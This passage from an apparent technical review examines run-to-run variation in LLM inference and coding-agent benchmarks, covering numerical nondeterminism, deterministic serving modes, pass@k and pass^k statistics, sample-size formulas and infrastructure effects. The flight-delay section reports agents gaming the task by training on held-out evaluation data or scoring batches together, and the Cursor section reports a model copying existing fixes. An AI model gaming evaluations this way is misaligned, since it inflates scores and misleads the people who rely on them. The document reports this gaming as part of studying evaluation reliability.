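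Many of these differences leave the final answer unchanged. Xin and colleagues gave SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Qi and colleagues found that a change in the batch altered 2 of 188 function calls (about 1%), which are the same kind of output as an agent's tool calls. A typical run by Bjarnason and colleagues has about 31 tool calls. If each call independently had the same risk of changing, 28% of runs would contain at least one changed call. The true rate could be quite different because it depends on the model, the server and the task.

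### Number formats, hardware and expert routing

A number format with more digits makes each rounding error smaller. BF16 has between two and three significant decimal digits, FP16 slightly more than three, and the 32-bit format FP32 about seven. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in all three formats at temperature 0. They tested each format on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes.

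The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers change the score substantially. On an easy set of programming problems, the corresponding standard deviations were 1.67, 1.28 and 0.37 points. The two models without long reasoning varied less. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in much larger models.

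These results hold whoever is right about parallel cores, because the researchers changed the batch size and the hardware deliberately. They also show that higher precision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the texts differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so the researchers built LayerCast as a compromise. It stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 when needed for a calculation.

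Different types of GPU can produce different text even with the same software and batch size. Software libraries select different kernels for each type, and the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary by generation. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16, the text differed on at least one of the three GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. With the group's own kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, the text differed for only one problem, in one of 12 combinations.

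The researchers also traced some differences to the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight had different prompts. On some tests this produced differences in up to 37.6% of cases, which looked like a hardware effect until the researchers used the same date in every prompt.

The inference engine can also affect the output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares four engines on school mathematics problems run in batches of four. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 78.6% of the problems on SGLang and 74.1% on LMDeploy. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the four engines were within 0.22 percentage points of each other.

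Expert routing can also make small errors grow. Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, contain a set of smaller networks known as experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the selection, and the token then goes through different calculations. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports a test of this sensitivity that added random noise to a model's input. At the highest noise level reported, the overlap between the experts selected with and without noise fell to 0.53, where 1 means the same experts. Because the noise was deliberate, the test doesn't show how often ordinary rounding changes which experts are selected.

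The evidence that mixture-of-experts models vary more on a real server is mixed. Xin and colleagues tested whether changes in the batch altered a model's output probabilities in SGLang. The probabilities changed in 5 of 26 tests for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and in 9 of 26 for Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts. But on the mathematics problems, Qwen's text changed for 790 problems and Llama's for 484. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the experts.

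### Deterministic inference and its cost

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode with batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which also works at temperatures above 0 and uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. When LMSYS tested SGLang's mode on Qwen3-8B, all 50 runs of a given prompt produced the same text, while the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts.

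Modes that make answers repeatable are slower because they add numbers in a fixed order, which can't adapt to the size of the batch. How much slower depends on the workload and on who measured it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which SGLang's repeatable mode slowed down all 11 requests, although only one needed a repeatable answer.

| Measured by | Engine and workload | Result in deterministic mode |
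|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, three workloads of 256 requests | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 requests at once | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models on four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same two models | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token |

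*CoRun* (2026) likewise reports that batch-invariant kernels more than double response time and cut tokens per second by up to 74%. The highest figures come from people developing faster alternatives, while LMSYS was measuring its own software. Some of the extreme ratios in the *Detent* experiment also come from overloaded servers, where a slower engine builds up a queue that delays every request. A team that needs deterministic inference should therefore measure the slowdown on its own workload.

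The alternatives avoid some of this cost in different ways:

- **Detent** keeps several fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones the engine uses, so the batch no longer affects the selection. Xin and colleagues report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.
- **LLM-42** generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in groups of tokens of a fixed size. If a token differs, the engine goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction, and requests that don't need repeatable text skip the check.
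- **BlockLock** gives a protected request the same amount of space in every batch, so the standard kernels treat it the same way each time. Qi and colleagues measured a delay of less than 1% compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, but the text repeats only while the batch size stays the same.

The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang don't guarantee identical results for every model. Qin and colleagues tested each engine with two types of attention kernel and checked whether the scores for the next token were identical down to the last bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some tests in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 tests with different batches and in none of 90 tests that divided the prompt differently. vLLM's list of tested models includes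 Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, which is a reason to check the list before relying on the deterministic mode. Different scores don't always change the text, since the top-scoring tokens usually aren't nearly tied.

### What users of hosted models can control

Users of a hosted model can't choose the batch, the type of GPU, the number format or the kernels. With GPT-5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, they can't choose the temperature either. Setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, removes the random draw but not the effects of rounding.

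A seed can repeat the random numbers, but the probabilities can still change with the load on the server. According to SGLang's documentation, a seed in a request works in the normal mode, but only the deterministic mode adds the batch-invariant kernels. A user who sends a seed to a hosted model therefore can't count on identical text unless the provider also runs the model deterministically.

Users can control the request itself and how many times they send it. They can save the full prompt, including any date or directory that the scaffold inserts, to check that two requests were identical. For evaluations, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above 0 over several runs and reporting the average accuracy, the average length and the spread. They recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run, but only people who run the model themselves can choose it.

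A team that needs exactly the same text every time can run an open model on its own hardware in a deterministic mode, keeping the software and settings the same. Even then, a coding agent's run repeats only if its tools return the same output each time.

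## How small differences change the outcome, and how this is measured

Most differences in a model's text don't affect the outcome. An agent may write "Let me look at the tests" in one run and "I'll look at the tests" in the next, then open the same file and produce the same patch both times. A difference can change the outcome when it alters a command or an edit, because the tool then returns a different result and the model continues from that result.

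### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how long two runs of the same task stay identical by finding the first token that differs:

$$\tau_{\text{div}}(i,j)=\min\{k : t^i_k \neq t^j_k\}$$

Here $t^i_k$ is the token at position $k$ of run $i$, counting from the end of the prompt that both runs share. For the two Django runs described earlier, the value is 94, which the model reached before calling any tool. "Let me search" and "Let me check" mean nearly the same thing, but the first led to a narrow search and a failed run, and the second led to a wider search and a successful run.

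The example shows that a difference with no apparent meaning can precede opposite results, but a single pair of runs can't show that the choice of word caused the failure. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

Runs usually diverge much sooner. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 with a temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 with a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it came at token 9 with a temperature of 0.6 and at token 32 with a temperature of 0. All four positions are within about the first 1% of the trajectory. Runs still diverge at temperature 0, for the numerical reasons given in the previous section. Greedy decoding delays the first difference by only a few dozen tokens, so nearly the whole run can be affected.

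An early split between runs is a poor predictor of failure, however. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times each on questions that require searching and reading several documents. It measured how well agreement between runs at the second step predicted a correct final answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Second-step agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.60 across the four models. Agreement between the final answers predicted correctness better, at 0.62 to 0.78.

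Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, since each step is another chance for runs to diverge. They did not test this separately, and Mehta's figures for 50 SWE-bench tasks don't show a simple link between length and variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 averaged 10.5, but Claude's step count varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 17.7% of the mean, against 30.3% for GPT-5). These figures measure the length of runs, and two runs of equal length can still end differently.

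### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

To measure how much these differences change a benchmark score, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on two scaffolds at two temperatures (0 and the one recommended for each model). Each of these 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own GPUs and used Devstral-2 through its maker's service, so a fault in one server set-up can't account for the results. Both scaffolds kept the full history of each run, so the experiment didn't measure how much variation a scaffold adds when it shortens the history, as many commercial ones do.

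The table gives the average resolve rate over ten runs, in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
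| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at temperature 0 scored 19.8% in one run and 25.2% in another. A developer who got the first score before changing the scaffold and the second afterwards could have reported a 5.4-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

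Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. The increases may be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, but no pair showed the decrease that experimenters hope for. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

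### pass@k and pass^k

The average resolve rate leaves out how consistently an agent solves each task, which pass@k (at least one of $k$ runs succeeds) and pass^k (all $k$ succeed) bring in. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both by counting groups of $k$ runs. For a single task that the agent solves in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

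The symbol $\binom{m}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. In 4 of them all three runs are failures, so pass@3 is $1-4/120$, or 96.7%. In 20 of them all three are successes, so pass^3 is $20/120$, or 16.7%. Other values of $k$ give:

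| $k$ | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.4% |

pass@5 reaches 100% because the ten runs include only four failures, so any five of them must include a success. With a true success rate of 60%, the real figure would be 99%.

Counting the groups of three gives an estimate of pass^3 that is correct on average. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is $p$, each group has a probability of $p^3$ of containing only successes. Cubing the observed rate of 0.6 is simpler and gives 21.6%, but this method gives too high an estimate on average, because an observed rate that is too high raises the cube more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it.

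DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. This means that in five runs per task, the agent would succeed every time on 15.5% of tasks, fail every time on 47.1%, and have mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If the agent solved each task either always or never, both would be 34.4%. The actual results fall between these two cases. The agent nearly always fails many tasks, nearly always solves some, and has mixed results on a large group.

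Devstral-2 on nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so five runs would include both passes and failures on 27.1% of the tasks. The same model on R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained the most from retries in the experiment, with a pass@5 24.9 points higher than its pass@1. Consistency therefore depends on the combination of model and scaffold, as the score does.

### How unstable tasks add up to a stable score

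The success probabilities of single tasks also determine how much the benchmark score moves between runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$. As noted for outcome consistency, the variance of one run's result is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 0.25. The score is the average of $N$ such results. If they are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum of the results by $N$ divides the variance by $N^2$:

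$$\text{SD}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

For 500 tasks, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. An agent reaches this limit only if it has a 50% chance of solving each task. The agent described earlier, which always solves the same 250 tasks, has a standard deviation of zero.

Two runs of an agent can differ on many tasks even when the standard deviation of its score is only 1 or 2 points. Five runs of DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym gave mixed results on 37.4% of 500 tasks. Five runs form ten pairs. If one run's result on a task differs from the other four, 4 of the pairs differ, and if two differ from the other three, 6 do. On average, two runs therefore differ on between 15% and 22% of the tasks, which is 75 to 112 tasks.

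Comparing only the total scores of two runs misses most of the changes in which tasks are solved, because most of the tasks that only the first run solves are offset by others that only the second run solves. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the two scores typically differ by about 2 points, or ten tasks.

The same figures can be used to check the formula. Two runs disagree on task $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so a disagreement rate of 15% to 22% implies a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points if tasks are independent. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points, so the independence assumption seems reasonable here. It can fail if, for example, an overloaded server makes many tasks time out in the same run. Those tasks then fail together, and the standard deviation can exceed the 2.2-point limit.

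The overall score of *AgentLens*, the 32-scenario test mentioned in the first section, is even steadier, though results on individual scenarios are similarly unstable. Of the 16 scenarios that gave mixed results over five runs, three passed once, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times. By the formula above, the pass rate over all 32 scenarios should have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The published quality score averages this pass rate with five ratings from a language model, so those 6 points add only about 1 point of variation to the score, whose measured standard deviation was 0.94. The developers take this low figure as a sign that their small test is stable. That is fair for the overall score, which they use to compare versions of their agent, but a user who repeated one of the 16 mixed scenarios would often get a different result.

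### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new scaffold has raised an agent's score. The agent runs $n$ times on the whole benchmark with each scaffold, and in both cases the score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. The standard deviation is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for each average and $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for the difference between the two averages.

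The developer first sets a threshold for calling a difference real. At $z_1=1.96$ times this last figure, two equally good versions would be mistaken for different ones 5% of the time. A true improvement of size $\delta$ also has to clear the threshold reliably. To do so in 80% of experiments, it has to lie a further $z_2=0.84$ standard deviations above it. This gives $\delta=(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

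$$n=\frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues used the median standard deviation from their experiment, 1.5 points. To detect an improvement of 2 points, $n$ is $2\times2.80^2\times1.5^2/2^2=8.8$, so each version needs 9 runs. Halving the improvement to 1 point quadruples $n$ to 35.3, so each version needs 36 runs. With the lowest standard deviation they measured (0.7 points), detecting a 1-point improvement would take 8 runs per version, and with the highest (1.8 points) it would take 51.

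Each of these runs covers all 500 tasks, so a test for a 1-point improvement at the median takes 36,000 attempts, which few teams can afford. A developer who runs each version only once can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Even with no true difference between the versions, their scores would differ by at least 2 points in roughly a third of such comparisons and by at least 3 points in about a sixth.

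The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the developer knows $\sigma$. Scores in 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for normality, although with ten scores each the test can't detect small departures. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because estimating $\sigma$ takes several runs. Repeating the benchmark reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. The result still applies only to these 500 tasks, and another set of tasks might favour the other version.

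### Fifty-two runs of one task

The models in that experiment are much weaker than those now available, and a benchmark reduces each run to a pass or a fail. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) uses newer open models and a single task with a continuous score. The agent tries to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers then score the resulting program on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scores 0.7148.

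The main experiment combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Almost every run improved the program, but by very different amounts. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart, so two runs of the same pairing could easily differ by more than those averages did. Hardly any of this variation came from the measurement. Scoring error was about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002.

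Comparisons based on only a few runs of each agent were therefore unreliable. The researchers took every possible set of three runs from two agents on the same model and compared the averages. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. They then used a rounded version of the formula above, $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$, to calculate how many runs it would take to tell the agents apart. For the two agents with the widest gap on the same model, it would take from 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3, a larger model tested later, to 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. Even the effect of replacing the smaller GLM model with the larger one, which raised the average by 0.0091, was hard to see in single runs. When one run of each was compared, the smaller model won 28% of the time.

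Some of the variation came from agents that broke the rules. In five of the 312 runs, the agent's program trained on labelled data that was reserved for evaluation. In another five, the program computed features from the batch of flights it was supposed to score one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. A team that picks the best of many runs by score alone is therefore quite likely to pick one that broke the rules.

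With the rule-breaking runs excluded, the best of three attempts had a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, nearly as large a gain as switching to the bigger GLM model. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad results. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. A user can therefore get a good program with far fewer attempts than it takes to tell which agent is better. This requires a reliable way to choose among the attempts, which the evaluation data provided here. The figures also come from a single machine-learning task, and results may differ for tasks such as bug fixes, which either work or don't.

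### Recent commercial models

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a code base, writing tests, and restructuring code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times. The last column of the table is pass^3 divided by pass@1. This ratio is the probability that, after one successful run, two more runs of the same task also succeed.

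| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass^3 | Chance that two more runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, Codex CLI | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| GPT 5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, mini-SWE-agent | 31.8% | 21.1% | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| GLM 5, mini-SWE-agent | 24.0% | 11.6% | 48% |
| Minimax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 15.2% | 6.0% | 39% |

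Even the best agents fail to repeat about a quarter to a third of their successes in this sense. In the two rows for GPT 5.4, the richer scaffold, Codex CLI, raised the average by 5.5 points over mini-SWE-agent, but it raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by only 0.3 points, or one task. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that the agent solves some of the time.

The language model that graded parts of these tasks may account for a little of the variation. It graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of checklist items. A question about a code base has about ten such items, and the agent has to satisfy all of them. If the items are independent, the grader's verdict would vary on at least one item in roughly 8% of answers, which is too few to explain the gaps in the table.

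*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest closed models with repeated runs. Its benchmark has agents build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. The main score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives less credit for later requests if earlier ones went badly, to reflect the chance that a dissatisfied user would have given up. The researchers ran seven closed models three times each on the OpenHands scaffold.

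| Model | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

A standard deviation of 0.028 is 2.8 points out of 100, more than for any configuration in the SWE-bench experiment. But this score averages 32 applications, while the SWE-bench score averages 500 tasks, and less of the variation cancels out when there are fewer independent parts. The upper limit on the standard deviation is 8.8 points for 32 parts, compared with 2.2 for 500. The larger standard deviation therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.6 is less consistent than Qwen3-32B.

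### Whether stronger models vary less

The *EvoWeb* table suggests that better models vary less between runs, since the two best models have the smallest standard deviations and the worst has the largest. Haiku 4.5 is an exception, as it ranks second from the bottom but varied less than Opus 4.8. Nukrai and colleagues call these standard deviations coarse. Each comes from only three runs, and a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three normally distributed scores extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Fable 5 may well be unusually steady, but three runs are too few to establish this.

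As a model improves, its score on a fixed benchmark must eventually become steadier, because fewer tasks have uncertain outcomes. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the formula for the standard deviation gives an upper limit of 2.2 points for an agent that solves half of them, 1.8 points for one that solves 80% and 1.0 point for one that solves 95%. Very low scores are also steadier. Qwen3-32B on nano-agent had the lowest standard deviation in its experiment, 0.7 points, largely because it failed most tasks every time. A model can therefore seem consistent partly because the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it, and its scores can vary more again on tasks nearer the limit of its ability.

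Comparing agents with similar scores is more informative. In *SWE Atlas*, Opus 4.6 on mini-SWE-agent and Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Code both solved just under 32% of tasks on average. Opus succeeded in all three runs on 21.1% of tasks and Sonnet on only 14.4%, a difference of about 19 tasks. The different scaffolds may explain part of this gap, but agents with similar average scores can evidently differ in consistency.

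In the flight-delay experiment, the best pairing, pi with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.0125. Its score was not near a ceiling that would have limited the variation. The Princeton study of general-purpose agents described earlier likewise found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Stronger models solve more tasks every time, which is what most users care about, but the evidence doesn't show that they are more predictable on tasks that are difficult for them. Every recent model in these experiments varied too much from run to run for one run to be enough to compare it with a close competitor.

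### Ranking the leaders

Models at the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores. Mehta tested how often a single run puts models in the wrong order, using 200 of his question-answering tasks. Averaged over all runs, the four models scored 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%. He drew one run per question for each model, ranked the models and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the order differed from the one based on all runs. These were not coding tasks, but gaps of 1 or 2 points between neighbouring models are just as typical of coding benchmarks.

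Leading scores on SWE-bench Verified have passed 80%. Suppose two agents both have a true resolve rate of 80% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That standard deviation is about as far below the upper limit as DeepSWE-preview's was. If each agent runs once, one will appear to lead by at least a point more than half the time. Detecting a true lead of 1 point would take 27 runs of the full benchmark per agent. A ranking based on one run per entry and gaps of about a point is therefore mostly chance, although a gap of 10 points would still be meaningful.

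Published margins of error can also be too narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues give GPT 5.4 in Codex CLI a margin of ±3.3 points, calculated as if all 852 runs were independent. Three runs of the same task tend to agree, so they provide less information than runs of three different tasks. Correcting for this with their pass^3 figure widens the margin to between 4.5 and 5.2 points, if the 284 tasks are treated as a sample of all tasks of their kind. GPT 5.4 leads Opus 4.7 by only 1.6 points. Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank their top two models, Fable 5 (0.694) and Kimi K3 (0.684), because the gap is within the variation between runs and they ran Kimi K3 only once.

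Extra runs can't correct a score that is wrong for reasons other than variation between runs. Raghavendra and colleagues note that OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because models may have seen the solutions during training. A model that has memorised a fix tends to reproduce it in every run, which raises its score and reduces the standard deviation between runs.

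## Repeating a result on another machine or at a later date

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points even on an unchanged set-up. A second laboratory checking a result, or the same team repeating it a year later, usually has a different machine, newer software and perhaps a different model under the same name.

### What "identical conditions" has to include

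The conditions of a run are everything that can affect the model's text or the results of its tools. One is the container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs that lets a tester start the same environment on any machine. The table shows one way each condition can change without the user knowing.

| Condition | Unnoticed change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A general name such as `gpt-4o` starts to refer to a newer release | Use a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` |
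| Scaffold version | The program updates itself overnight | Turn off updates and record the version |
| Prompt | The scaffold inserts the date, or its maker edits the standing instructions | Save the full text sent to the model |
| Container image | The publisher rebuilds it under the same label | Refer to it by a hash of its contents |
| Package versions | A list without version numbers brings in the newest releases | List the exact version of every package |
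| Network | A web page or download disappears | Block access or store the responses |
| Clock | A security certificate in the test data expires | Run the tests with a fixed date |
| Memory and processor | Other programs on the machine use more of them | Set and report the limits |
| Time limit | A busy server answers slowly, so fewer steps fit within the limit | Record the timeouts |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the sampling settings and the rule that ends a run. It recommends recording both the settings the user requested and those actually sent to the provider, since the two can differ.

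### Memory, processor and network limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor capacity for its task, even for a moment. The service behind the leaderboard lets containers exceed these amounts briefly.

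Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. Container errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this rise. With three times the recommended resources, errors had already fallen to 2.1%, but the change in the score was still small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points, so the extra resources were also helping the agent solve tasks.

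In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some LLMs begin by installing several large data-science packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which of two LLMs scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the usual memory, the score on 227 tasks, each run ten times, was 1.54 points higher. The formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points for such a difference, so the gain may be due to chance, although the score rose steadily with memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the entries used the same resources. Its staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day,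 but they haven't measured this.

Network access can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which makes a code editor and the model Composer 2.5, restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro and sealed each repository's stored history. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had found that in 63% of its successes, Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Those successes account for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, which suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without copying. Cursor made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

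### Hosted models and scaffolds that change after release

Users of a commercial model can't control what happens on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in traffic distribution. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. In an evaluation, such a fault could make many runs fail together.

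Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, which put Thai characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. A third, in the compiler for one type of chip, sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy.

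In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse because of changes to the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three:

- **4 March to 7 April:** the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, so the model did less thinking before it acted.
- **26 March to 10 April:** in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn.
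- **16 to 20 April:** a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. On one evaluation, this lowered the results of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a team using the same models through its own scaffold would have seen no change. A team using Claude Code with its default settings could have got different results in February, March and April.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of Claude Code than the public. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved session files, which found that Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but such records can reveal a change that a few disappointing runs couldn't establish.

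OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints and found several small causes but no single large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and accuracy fell when the scaffold summarised a long history several times. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also compared the tokens that different versions had sent to the model over several months and found two extra newline characters, which had no effect on performance.

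According to the developer Fitch, the team missed another fault. A release of Codex CLI on 1 October 2025 silently changed the environment variables (settings that programs read from the system) for every program that Codex started. Fitch reported the fault to OpenAI in January 2026.

### Repeating published studies of commercial models

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated the experiments from those five up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per paper. They reproduced two of the five only in part and the other three not at all.

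Most of the obstacles had little to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Among the 18 that looked complete, the most common problems were missing files (six papers), package versions (six), errors in the code (five) and models that OpenAI had withdrawn (five). Some papers had several. Researchers can often repair code or find an older package, but they can't restore access to a withdrawn model.

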